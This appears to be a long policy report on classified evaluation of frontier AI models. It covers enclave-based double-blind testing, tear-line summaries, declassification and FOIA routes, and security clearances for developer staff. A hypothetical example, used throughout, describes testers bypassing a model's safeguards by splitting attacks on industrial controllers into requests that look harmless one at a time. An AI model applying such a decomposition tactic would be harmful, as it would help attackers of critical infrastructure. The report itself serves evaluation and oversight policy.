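The added noise also provides differential privacy, which means that replacing any one hidden task would hardly change the probability of each possible answer. This makes it hard to learn much about a single task, but the noise gives much weaker protection to a pattern across 20 tasks, such as the model's strength against controllers. With only 100 tasks, an agency would probably do better to limit retests and write new tasks for each one.

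### Running a secret test on a private model

Testers first have to run their tasks on the model. If they use the developer's online service, they expose the tasks to the developer. If the developer instead gives them the model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training), it risks losing valuable property. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

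A secure enclave can reduce both risks. It is a computing environment whose memory is encrypted by the hardware, so even the computer's owner cannot read the contents. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the software, which lets both sides check what will run before they send anything.

For a double-blind test, the developer sends its model to the enclave and the testers send their tasks. Each side reviews the other's code. Either side may redact secret parts of its own code if a software check shows that those parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, sends the result to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

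Trask, Messing and colleagues explain the principle with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. An enclave can compare the balances and report only the answer. The poorer millionaire still learns that the other's balance is higher than his own, so the answer reveals something about the balances even though the amounts stay secret.

The non-profit OpenMined tried an early version in 2024 with Anthropic and UK AISI, the British AI testing institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the participants replaced their real secrets with GPT-2 (an old public model) and five rows from a biology dataset. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including only 1 minute and 11 seconds of waiting for the computers. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing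 Technologies* (2025) notes that Anthropic could read the evaluation code but not the biology questions. In the invented test, readable code might reveal the secret order of requests.

CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) lists national security among the reasons data, models or benchmarks might need to stay confidential. The work will use PySyft, OpenMined's software for controlling tests that involve such material, and will inform voluntary standards and advice on measuring AI systems. The announcement gives no date for results and does not say that CAISI will use the method for classified tests.

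In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in what it called the first double-blind tests of a proprietary frontier-class model (one among the most advanced). AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, used unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an AI benchmark developer, on topics including weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google could not see the prompts and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. They suggest the method could suit cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. The technical report describes a working procedure but gives no scores for the model.

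The pilot also fell short of the full design. AVERI accepted that some of Google's proprietary code could not go through the inspection or the software check. Enclaves protect users on the assumption that the cloud provider and the chip maker will not collude against them. Here Google was both the developer and the cloud provider, and its own services verified the software's fingerprint. An agency with classified tasks would probably want someone else to verify it.

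The pilot used a single graphics processor, but the largest models need many, and an observer might learn something from the timing of messages between processors. A realistic hacking test would also need a simulated network for the model to attack, probably inside the enclave.

If the enclave releases only a total out of 100, dishonest code can smuggle out at most 6.7 bits through that number in each run. But leaving the enclave does not declassify the number, so if an official has marked the score for group A Secret, it remains Secret.

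The engineers might learn less than they would from an ordinary test. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses. For a classified test, an official would have to clear both for release before the engineers could use them to fix the model.

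## Writing a summary that still supports a decision

After an official marks the secret parts of a test report, someone still has to write a text that readers without clearances can act on. Deleting the secret paragraphs is not enough. In the invented test, that would leave a total of 60 tasks out of 100 and hide the model's unusual strength against industrial controllers. US intelligence agencies use a tear-line summary for this, which restates the substance of a secret report and leaves out how the government obtained it. The releasable text on paper reports stood below a line, so a reader could tear it off and pass it on.

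### The rules for tear-lines

The rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 209, *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, issued in September 2012 by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the 18 US intelligence agencies. ODNI's list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included Directive 209 in July 2026, and a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists showed no later version.

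Under the directive, agencies write tear-lines for the broadest possible readership and leave out sensitive sources, methods and operational details. A tear-line must have fewer sharing restrictions than the original, but it can still be classified, because the directive calls for a lower classification only "when possible". A Top Secret report can therefore have a Secret tear-line, which an uncleared engineer is not allowed to read.

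Intelligence agencies must generally attach a tear-line to reports that contain threat information. The directive specifically requires one for threat reports marked ORCON, which readers may not share without the originating agency's permission, though it exempts the president's daily brief and some other products. Raw threat information needs an unclassified tear-line if it identifies particular Americans, US targets or places, or methods of attack.

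If a report has no tear-line, or the tear-line omits something important, an intelligence agency that received the report can ask the originator for a new one. The request must name the intended readers and use. It may also propose wording, which the originator must approve. The originator normally has seven days to respond, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to Americans or to critical infrastructure. If it refuses, it must give reasons, and the requesting agency can appeal to the head of the originating agency and then to the Director of National Intelligence. The seven-day deadline would fit within the 30 days of early access under Executive Order 14409.

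It is unclear how far these rules apply to classified AI tests. The NSA is an intelligence agency, but CAISI, CISA and the NNSA are not. Even at the NSA, the directive covers only "intelligence reports and products", and a record of how an American company's model performed on 100 tasks may not count as either. The directive also gives developers and bank regulators no right to request a tear-line, so they would have to persuade an intelligence agency, such as the Treasury's intelligence office, to request one. The originator may then leave out whole categories of information, including sensitive compartmented information, a specially restricted kind of intelligence that includes much of what the NSA collects.

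The facts and judgments in a tear-line must be consistent with the original report. Directive 208, ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017), extends this requirement to confidence levels and the language of probability. If the full report says a model would "probably" help an attacker, the tear-line may not say "might" or "will" instead.

But a summary can be consistent with the original and still mislead, as the bare total of 60 would in the invented test. Neither directive expressly forbids this kind of omission. The closest rule is Directive 208's instruction that agencies include context that helps the reader understand.

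Agencies must also tell tear-line readers if they change their assessment of a source's credibility or context. For an AI test, this would mean telling everyone who received the summary if the testers later found five faulty controller tasks.

### From the full report to the summary

Neither directive sets out a drafting procedure. Directive 208 does rank its principles, however, and puts "Know Your Customers" first, so a writer should start from the reader's needs. Suppose the reader of the invented test is a water company. The writer could take these steps:

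1. Name the reader's decision. The company operates its pumps through industrial controllers, and must decide whether to cut off remote access to them before the model's release.
2. List the facts that the decision turns on. The company needs to know that the model is strong against controllers, that an ordinary customer could use it this way, and when the developer plans to release it. It does not need the total score or the name of the foreign military unit in the threat scenario.
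3. Replace sources and methods with neutral wording. The foreign unit becomes "attackers", and the exact order of requests becomes "requests that look harmless one at a time". If security researchers have already published the technique, the writer can cite them. Directive 208 tells agencies to use the least classified reporting when similar information of similar credibility exists at several levels.
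4. State confidence and limits. Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires certain intelligence products to describe their sources so that readers can judge them. A test summary can serve the same purpose by giving the number of tasks, the conditions, and anything important that the testers did not try.
5. Check the summary against the full report. A second person looks for contradictions, then lists what an ordinary reader would wrongly assume from the gaps.

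The writer can start the summary before the secret report is finished. The 2008 version of Directive 208, which ODNI has since replaced, encouraged agencies to consider writing the less restricted document first, with notes showing where a more highly classified one existed. Testers could likewise draft an open account of the test first and put the secret details in separate paragraphs. This would probably be quicker than paraphrasing a long Top Secret report during the early-access period.

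### Four summaries of the same test

Suppose that the testers in the invented example left the model's safeguards on, used an ordinary customer account and attacked simulated controllers. A writer could summarise the result at four levels of detail:

- Designation: This model is a covered frontier model.
- Score: This model completed 60 of 100 hacking tasks. The threshold for a covered frontier model is 50. The model would probably pass again on a new set of similar tasks.
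- Conditions: The score summary, plus: The testers left the safeguards on and used an ordinary customer account. The model did much better in one of the five groups of tasks than in the others.
- Controllers: The conditions summary, plus: The strong group was taking over industrial controllers, where the model completed 18 of 20 tasks, against 42 of the other 80. The testers split each controller task into requests that looked harmless one at a time. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The testers did not attack a working plant.

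The official's markings allow the designation and score summaries to go to anyone. Before releasing the conditions summary, the official would have to decide whether the uneven result can be public, since the names of the five groups are unclassified and a reader could guess which one stood out. The controllers summary is Secret. It still qualifies as a tear-line because the full report is Top Secret, but the official would have to lower the marking before uncleared readers could receive it.

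The table shows which decisions each summary would support. Its last column comes from removing one detail at a time from the controllers summary until a sensible reader might decide differently.

| Decision | Designation | Score | Conditions | Controllers | First detail whose loss changes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer delays the release | No | No | Yes | Yes | The safeguards were on |
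| Developer restricts access | No | No | Yes, but for all uses | Yes, for work on controllers | An ordinary account was enough |
| Developer builds a safeguard | No | No | No | Partly | The testers split up the requests |
| CISA warns users | In general terms | In general terms | In general terms | Yes, operators of controllers | The strong group was controllers |

Many tests use a version of the model with reduced safeguards, so a developer that learns only that its model is covered may assume that the version it releases will be safe enough. If the developer also learns that the testers got past the full safeguards, it has a strong reason to delay the release. It has less reason to restrict ordinary customers if the testers needed special access.

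Choosing a safeguard is the hardest decision for a summary to support. Engineers who know only that the model is good at attacking controllers might train it to refuse open requests to attack one, which it may already do. Even if they also know that the testers split up the requests, they would still have to find the exact sequence, so the controllers summary gets only a "partly".

A warning is useful only if it reaches the right people. If CISA announces that a model with strong hacking skills is coming, that gives a water company no more reason to act than it gives a bookshop.

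Adding the score to the designation does not change any of the four decisions. A score of 95 might persuade a developer to delay for longer, but a developer would learn little from a score of 60 about what to do. Yet the score is easy to release, because it looks informative and reveals little about the test. A writer who wants to add just one sentence to the designation would do better to say that the safeguards were on.

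### A check with two readers

Under Directive 208, agencies are to ask their customers for feedback. Uncleared readers can say that a summary is vague, but not which missing fact would have changed their minds. The check proposed below is meant to address this problem, though neither directive requires it.

The agency picks two people who do the same job, such as bank supervisors or safety engineers. One has a clearance and reads the full report, and the other reads only the summary. They separately answer the same yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would delay the model's release, and the agency counts how often they disagree. A second cleared person also reads the full report and answers the questions, because two people with the same information will sometimes disagree.

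Suppose an agency tries this on 25 past reports, with four decisions for each, and gets these invented results:

| Decision | Disagreements between the two cleared readers | Disagreements between the first cleared reader and the uncleared reader |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the release | 2 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| Restrict access | 3 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Build a safeguard | 3 of 25 | 14 of 25 |
| Warn users | 2 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
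| Total | 10 of 100 | 28 of 100 |

The summaries appear to account for about 18 of the 28 disagreements. Eleven of those 18 concern safeguards, so the agency should first review what it withholds from engineers. The 95% intervals for the disagreement rate are about 6–17% for the cleared pair and 20–37% for the mixed pair. These intervals are somewhat too narrow because four decisions about the same report are not independent, but the gap between the pairs is large enough to take seriously.

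The agency should also count how many disagreements go in each direction. If the cleared reader would act and the uncleared reader would not in 22 of the 28 cases, the summaries make the findings sound too mild. If most of the disagreements go the other way, the summaries are causing unnecessary alarm.

The agency also needs some reports for which the sensible decision is to do nothing. If the cleared reader would act in 95 of 100 cases, an uncleared reader could agree 95 times by always choosing to act, without reading anything.

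The agency could then add a sentence to each summary, perhaps about the testing conditions, and give the new versions to a different uncleared reader. If disagreements fell from 28 to 19, the official would have a rough measure of how much the sentence helped, to weigh against the harm of releasing it. Some of the fall could be due to the change of reader, so several readers would be better than one.

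The check can itself reveal classified information. If the agency tells the uncleared reader that the cleared one would have warned water companies, it reveals which systems are at risk. The agency would have to keep the individual answers secret and consider whether the totals can be public. A disagreement shows that the missing information affected the choice, but not that the uncleared reader chose badly, because the cleared reader may be wrong.

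### Audits of cyber threat sharing

The best-measured parallel is the sharing of cyber threat information with companies. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 set up a voluntary exchange of indicators, which are technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious internet address or a phishing email's sender. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs the main system, Automated Indicator Sharing, which opened in 2016. The Act required inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US departments, to report jointly to Congress every two years. The Homeland Security Department's inspector general (DHS OIG) separately audited the system.

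Some of the indicators come from classified sources. DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) describes how analysts removed the classified information and emailed the remaining indicators to an unclassified system because there was no automatic transfer. The background to an indicator could stay classified, so a company might learn that an address was dangerous but not who was using it or why the government thought so.

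Participation and volume have both changed sharply, according to DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025):

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
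| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

These volumes are a poor measure of how useful the system was. They fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped sharing over unspecified security concerns, according to The Record's report on an earlier audit. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from a single cybersecurity company, which supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. The earlier figures may also be unreliable, because the auditors could not validate CISA's claim that volume grew by more than 162% between 2019 and 2020.

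Recipients of the cyber threat indicators shared by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) repeatedly complained about missing context. In 2017 the department's auditors found that it had emphasised speed and volume, while its system lacked the quality and background information needed for an effective defence. Federal and private users interviewed for DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) said that most indicators did not contain enough context for decision makers to act. In the intelligence community inspector general's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), the Commerce Department reported that many indicators lacked the information needed to tell whether they were still relevant.

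Secrecy explains only part of this. The system carries unclassified indicators, and many come from companies or commercial sources, so nobody had to remove secrets from them. In its 2022 audit, DHS OIG blamed the system's limited functions, a staff shortage and external factors. The Treasury gave the most direct evidence about classification in the 2025 joint report. It said that information from other agencies was typically classified, which greatly reduced its practical value, and that declassified items often arrived without context. The Commerce and Justice Departments added that agencies had no means of moving indicators from classified systems to the unclassified ones that needed protection.

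This was an old problem. C4ISRNET's *How good is the government at threat information sharing* (2019) described a joint report from that year that found progress in sharing but listed classification levels among the remaining barriers.

CISA also tried sharing classified indicators without declassifying them, through a separate programme for a small number of critical infrastructure companies. It shared 1,347 in 2019, 13,163 in 2020 and 2,315 in 2023. It closed the programme in December 2023 and shared none in 2024, because it had decided that the indicators' assumed successes did not justify the cost of technology and staff. Auditors checked 30 classified indicators from each of 2019, 2020 and 2023 and found all of them properly classified, so correct marking was evidently not enough to make the information worth its cost.

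Some evidence is more favourable. The 2025 joint report concluded that sharing had improved and that agencies generally shared indicators in a timely and adequate way. For its 2025 audit, DHS OIG approached 135 participants, and the ten that responded, all private organisations, called the system useful and effective. People who had stopped using the system might have been less positive. The audits also did not test whether recipients would have made different decisions with the full classified background, which the two-reader check would measure.

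Agencies have tried to restore some of the missing context. CISA now scores each indicator so that recipients can filter out low-scoring ones, and a Treasury security team includes an indicator's origin whenever possible. Directive 209 similarly requires tear-lines in raw threat reports to label the source's credibility as "undetermined" or "potentially credible". A summary of an AI evaluation could also label each finding, for example by whether the testers repeated the result or saw it only once.

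The comparison with AI tests has limits. Automated Indicator Sharing handled more than ten million items in 2024, whereas CAISI had completed a little over 40 evaluations by May 2026. With so few evaluations, a person can write each AI summary for one reader, and recipients would not need software to sort them. A developer also has the model and can recover some of the missing detail by running its own tests, while a company that receives a suspicious internet address usually has no comparable way to learn what the government knows about it.

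AI findings are harder to share in another respect. A company can block a malicious address without knowing how the government discovered it, so an analyst can remove the source and keep the useful part. In the invented test, the analyst can use neutral wording to hide the foreign unit without removing anything the engineers need, but hiding the sequence of requests would remove information they need for part of the repair.

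## Getting the summary through declassification review

A water company can read the controllers summary from the invented test only if an official with the right authority lowers its Secret marking. US law provides five ways to get that decision.

| Route | Who decides | Time limit | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review by the originating agency | The official who classified the information, a successor or supervisor, or a delegate | None | No formal appeal for outsiders |
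| Release in the public interest | The agency's head or senior secrecy official | None | No right to court review |
| Mandatory declassification review | The originating agency | Ordinarily one year | Appeal within the agency, then to a panel |
| Review of Restricted Data | The Energy Department, sometimes with the Defense Department | None in the Atomic Energy Act | Court, if the review began with a freedom of information request |
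| Freedom of information request | The agency that holds the record | 20 working days | Appeal within the agency, then court |

### The agency that owns the secret

Under Executive Order 13526, the official who classified a fact may declassify it while still in the same post. The agency may also delegate this authority to other staff in writing. The Director of National Intelligence can order the release of information about intelligence sources and methods after consulting the agency concerned. Officials must declassify information as soon as it no longer meets the standards for classification, but they have no deadline for checking whether it does.

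For a cyber test, the owner would usually be the NSA. The writer sends the official the summary and the full report. The official checks each sentence against the classification guide, considers what an attacker could do with it, and then approves the summary, asks for changes or refuses. With a one-page summary and a good guide, this could take a day. This route is the only one that could regularly deliver a finding within the 30 days of early access under Executive Order 14409, but it depends entirely on whether the agency is willing.

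The order allows an agency's head or senior secrecy official, in "exceptional cases", to release a fact that still meets the standards for secrecy if the public interest outweighs the expected damage. Suppose the model in the invented test is already on sale and criminals are using it against water companies. Naming the vulnerable industrial controllers would show other attackers where to look, but water companies cannot disconnect them without knowing which they are. The case for release would be much weaker a month before the launch, when the developer could still hold the model back. An outsider can suggest such a release but has no right to a decision, and cannot ask a court to review one.

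### Mandatory review and the appeals panel

Mandatory declassification review lets an outsider make an agency reconsider whether a document should stay classified. The requester must describe the document well enough for staff to find it, which is difficult for someone who does not know that a test took place. The agency should ordinarily decide within a year. After a refusal, the requester has 60 days to appeal within the agency, which should normally answer within 60 working days.

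The next appeal goes to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Its members come from the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor's office. They can overrule the agency by majority vote, though the agency's head can appeal to the President. In an August 2026 notice, the Information Security Oversight Office called the panel the "court of last resort" and proposed to reform it.

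If an agency used all its normal time at both stages, about 15 months would pass before the panel began its review. That is roughly 15 of the 30-day access periods, and longer than many AI models stay in use.

Other rules make the procedure awkward for AI findings. Intelligence agencies accept these requests only from individual US citizens and permanent residents, so a developer could not apply to the NSA in its own name, although an American employee could. If an agency has reviewed the same information within the past two years, it may repeat its earlier answer, even if the developer has since repaired the model and so removed the main reason for secrecy. Requesters also cannot use the procedure for information that is the subject of a pending lawsuit.

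### Nuclear findings

The appeals panel has no power over Restricted Data, which falls under the Atomic Energy Act. The Energy Department may remove data from this category once it decides that publication would not cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". If the data mainly concern the military use of atomic weapons, the Defense Department must agree, and the President settles any dispute.

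When the department declassifies information, the decision applies everywhere that information appears. If officials declassified one step in enriching uranium so that they could publish a model's answer, that step would no longer be classified in any other document. They would rarely do that for a test summary. A writer would do better to leave the Restricted Data out and ask the department to confirm that nothing classified remains.

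An agency that receives a public request for a document containing Restricted Data must involve the Energy Department. The department can refuse the request under the exemption for information that another statute keeps secret. The requester can challenge the refusal in court, but would have to persuade a judge that the data are not Restricted Data.

### Why several owners take longer

An agency can release only its own classified information. In the hypothetical report, the hacking tasks might belong to the NSA, the account of the foreign military unit to another intelligence agency, and the details of how water companies defend themselves to CISA. The NSA would then need the other two agencies' agreement to publish the whole report.

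If three agencies each take ten working days and review the summary one after another, the review lasts six weeks and runs past the end of the access period. If they all start on the same day, it could take two weeks, but it can't finish before the slowest agency does. Suppose each agency has an 80% chance of finishing within 30 days, independently of the others. The chance that all three do is about 51%, and with five agencies it falls to about 33%. A disagreement over wording could mean the agencies have to review the summary again.

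The status report in *American Oversight v. DOS March 13 2026 Filing* (2026), from a records case unrelated to AI, gives an example of the sequence. The suit had begun the year before, and the Defense Department was still working out which of its documents fell within the request. It would then consult other agencies as necessary before estimating a date for its first release.

A writer can shorten the review by including secrets from fewer agencies. If the summary leaves out the foreign unit, the writer may have one fewer agency to consult, though that agency might still want to check the wording.

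### Freedom of information requests

Anyone, including a company, can ask a federal agency for records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The agency has 20 working days to say whether it will comply, and may take ten more in unusual circumstances, such as a need to consult another agency. A requester with an urgent reason can ask for faster processing, and the agency must rule on that within ten calendar days. If the agency refuses to release the records, the requester has at least 90 days to appeal within the agency, which has another 20 working days to decide. A requester who loses the appeal can sue. The judge decides afresh whether the law allows the agency to withhold the records, and can read them in private.

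Twenty working days are normally 28 calendar days. If a developer filed a request on the first day of the access period and the agency answered on its deadline, two days of the period would remain. A public holiday would reduce that to one, and the ten-day extension would end well after the period closed.

Agencies often miss the time limits for answering requests. The Office of the National Cyber Director (2026), the White House office that coordinates national cyber policy, reported a backlog of 239 requests for the second quarter of fiscal year 2026 (January to March) and 144 for the third, after staff processed 110 requests and received 13. At that pace, clearing the remaining backlog would take about four months if no new requests arrived. The office did not propose its own rules for handling requests until 31 March 2026, in *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act*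 (2026).

The wait can be far longer. The Justice Department told the Freedom of the Press Foundation that it would need 620 days to process a request for one legal memo about a jet that Qatar gave the US government, according to CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*.

Even if an agency answers a FOIA request quickly, anyone can get the released document, so the agency could not use a release to send engineers the secret sequence of requests.

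### The suit over the testing framework

The best-known FOIA case about secret AI testing concerns the programme's rules and the names of organisations with early access, not the test findings.

The dispute is over the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409. A White House official confirmed in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the framework was complete by the August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The framework was supposed to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property protection.

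The administration did not plan to publish the framework, and only companies in the process would receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Other companies, researchers and allied governments would have to guess how the reviews worked. People briefed on the framework described some of it anyway. It defined a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define "state-of-the-art", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Press reports described limits on employees' access to a covered model during the 30-day review. If those limits applied to safety engineers, the engineers might be unable to work on a fault even after the government told them about it.

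On 7 August the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, requested records from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) covered the framework's text, the companies involved or considered, and the framework's legal authority. It also covered the terms, companies and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software repairs under the same executive order. The group asked for faster handling, and for any parts of a document that the agencies could separate from secret material.

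Only the cyber office addressed the substance of the request within ten days. It wrote on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to search for and review the records. Protect Democracy treated this as a refusal to speed up the request and appealed within two days. The science office wanted the request delivered another way, and the group resent it on 25 August. The Treasury and the Commerce bureau did not respond in time, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026).

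The group sued on 1 September, in *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, No. 26-3064. Three of the agencies still had until 4 September under the ordinary 20-day limit, but the ten-day limit for deciding on faster handling had already passed. The Protect Democracy (2026) motion proposed an order requiring the agencies to finish their searches by 15 September and produce the records by 30 September, with an index justifying anything they withheld.

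Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argued that the records would lose much of their value if they came late. New models were going through the review every few weeks. GOLD EAGLE depended on legal protections for companies that share cyber threat information, and these were due to expire on 30 September unless Congress extended them. The memorandum cited earlier cases in which courts had set deadlines so that records would arrive in time for a public debate, including a debate about the expiry of parts of the Voting Rights Act.

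The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, documents identifying the "trusted partners" with early access, and records of the legal authority for both programmes.

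### The reply of 30 October

The cyber office answered for all four agencies on 30 October, 84 days after the original request, and released nothing. Protect Democracy posted the letter and index. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a small news site's account of those documents, describes 30 records totalling 60 pages. *White House withholds AI testing framework records* (Reed, 2026) gives the same totals.

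| Withheld records | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 27 emails and a letter telling AI developers which trusted partners the government had cleared | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The earliest of those messages predates the framework by five weeks, so the government was clearing partners before it had finished the rules. The index lists no document described as the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. The government cited only the draft order, not the signed version, as the legal authority for both programmes.

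Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. Claiming it for the framework is surprising, because in August a White House official had implied that the framework was unclassified, while refusing to "broadcast" it to everyone. The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. Protect Democracy relied on this, and its complaint expressly left the benchmarks and thresholds out of the request.

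Perhaps the official was wrong, the seven pages mention a secret threshold, or officials classified the document after the request arrived. Executive Order 13526 permits classification after a request if a senior official directs the decision for each document. Judges could ask who classified it and when, and whether everyone who received it at the developers held a clearance. According to Bot Mutiny, the letter claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage", a phrase that matches none of the order's three levels. The nearest is "exceptionally grave damage", the test for Top Secret.

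Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps from the public. The government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects the threat indicators and defensive measures that companies share with it. A list of attack signs from a developer would plainly qualify, but it is harder to see how government-written rules or the name of a bank with early access to a model would.

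Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. The government said the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists that developers had submitted. That is a reasonable argument if the developers picked the partners. If officials chose or rejected names for their own reasons, the final list is partly the government's decision, and the case for treating it as a company's secret is weaker.

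Exemption 5 protects internal government documents that a legal privilege would keep out of an ordinary lawsuit. The government invoked three privileges, which cover advice to the President, discussions before a decision, and communications with lawyers. These fit the draft order well, since it predates the final version and includes exchanges with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, but they fit the framework badly, because it was complete and the government had shown it to companies with their own interests in its contents. The presidential privilege may be the government's best argument. CBS News reported that it is harder to overcome in court than the other two. In a separate suit over a memo on military strikes against boats, a judge rejected the government's other two privilege claims but was still weighing the presidential one.

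FOIA also requires an agency to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The letter stated that none of the 60 pages contained such a part. This is plausible for an email that contains little besides a partner's name, but less so for the framework, since the published executive order already describes the scheme as voluntary and includes the 30-day limit. If the seven pages repeat any of that, officials could release those sentences and black out the rest. A privilege for presidential advice would be the main obstacle, because it can cover an entire document, including its facts.

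In the documents it reviewed for its 6 November report, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the agencies' claims. If Protect Democracy contests the claims, the agencies will ordinarily have to support them with sworn statements, and the judge may read the framework in private before deciding.

If Protect Democracy won, developers and the public would learn how the reviews work, but no one would be entitled to a score. Test results would be harder to obtain because the benchmarking process is classified, which strengthens a claim under Exemption 1. The NSA can also rely on a 1959 law that lets it withhold information about its activities. Courts accept that law under Exemption 3 even for unclassified records, so a developer that persuaded the NSA to declassify its model's score might still be unable to obtain the score through FOIA.

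### British exemptions

Section 23 of Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts anything that came from, or relates to, listed security bodies, including the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. This exemption is absolute, so it applies whatever the public interest in release. Section 24 covers other information that must be protected for national security, but an authority may withhold it only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. A minister can certify that either exemption applies, and a tribunal can review the certificate.

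UK AISI is part of a government department, so people can request information from it under the Freedom of Information Act. If its own staff devised and ran a hacking test, section 24 of the Act would probably govern the result, and officials would have to weigh the public interest. If GCHQ supplied the tasks, section 23 would cover them, and perhaps any result that revealed GCHQ's part in the work.

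The ordinary British deadline is also 20 working days, though an authority may take longer to weigh the public interest. A dissatisfied requester can ask for an internal review, complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal. Under section 24, the Commissioner and the tribunal can disagree with the government about the public interest. American judges have no equivalent power under Exemption 1. Once they accept that a document is properly classified, only the government can decide that the public needs it anyway.

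## Passing findings through cleared staff at companies and safety institutes

An agency can show a secret finding to a company employee who has a clearance and a need to know, without declassifying it. That employee could read the exact sequence of requests that defeated the model in the invented test, but could not share it with the uncleared engineers who would fix the model.

### Clearing the company and its staff

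Executive Order 14409 does not mention clearances for company staff. A developer has to get them under the general rules for government contractors, in title 32, part 117 of the federal regulations. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles most of this work and oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

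eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires a company to be sponsored by a federal agency or by a contractor that already has access, rather than apply on its own behalf. The company must need classified information for a legitimate government purpose, and a defence contract plainly meets this condition. The rule also mentions an "agreement", so an agency might be able to sponsor a developer based on a voluntary testing agreement. A developer that only wants to repair its commercial product would have a weaker case, unless the agency said that the government needed the repair too.

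DCSA then decides whether to approve the company itself, usually by granting it a facility clearance. The company must be organised under US law, operate in the United States or its territories, and have a record of lawful conduct. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for insider threats must all hold clearances. The Code of Federal Regulations lets one employee fill more than one of these posts, which helps small developers.

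Foreign investment can delay the approval. The company declares its foreign ties on a standard form, and officials judge whether a foreign interest could use them to reach classified information or disrupt classified work. The remedies in the Code of Federal Regulations depend on how much control the foreign investor has. If a sovereign wealth fund has no right to a board seat, a board resolution that excludes the fund from classified matters may be enough. If the fund has a seat but not control, the company may need a cleared US citizen as an outside director. If the fund controls the company, officials must generally also decide that the company's access to Top Secret information or Restricted Data is consistent with national security.

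Each employee who will read findings also needs a personal clearance and must sign a non-disclosure agreement with the government. The company can request these clearances while its own approval is pending, but no employee may read the findings until both the company's approval and that employee's clearance are granted.

A cleared company still needs separate permission to store classified material. DCSA takes 64 days on average to authorise a classified computer system, according to the minutes of NISPPAC (2026), a committee on which agencies and contractors discuss these rules. Contractors on the committee complained that accrediting facilities takes 12 to 18 months. They also said that one question on the foreign ownership form, about agreements with foreign persons, can take months to answer. A pilot scheme lets small defence contractors and universities use another company's approved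 classified systems instead of building their own. If the scheme were open to AI developers, it could save small ones much of the expense of building a system.

### How long it takes

DCSA's latest averages for contractors' staff, as ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported them, are:

| Stage of a first clearance | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the case | 21 days | 20 days |
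| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

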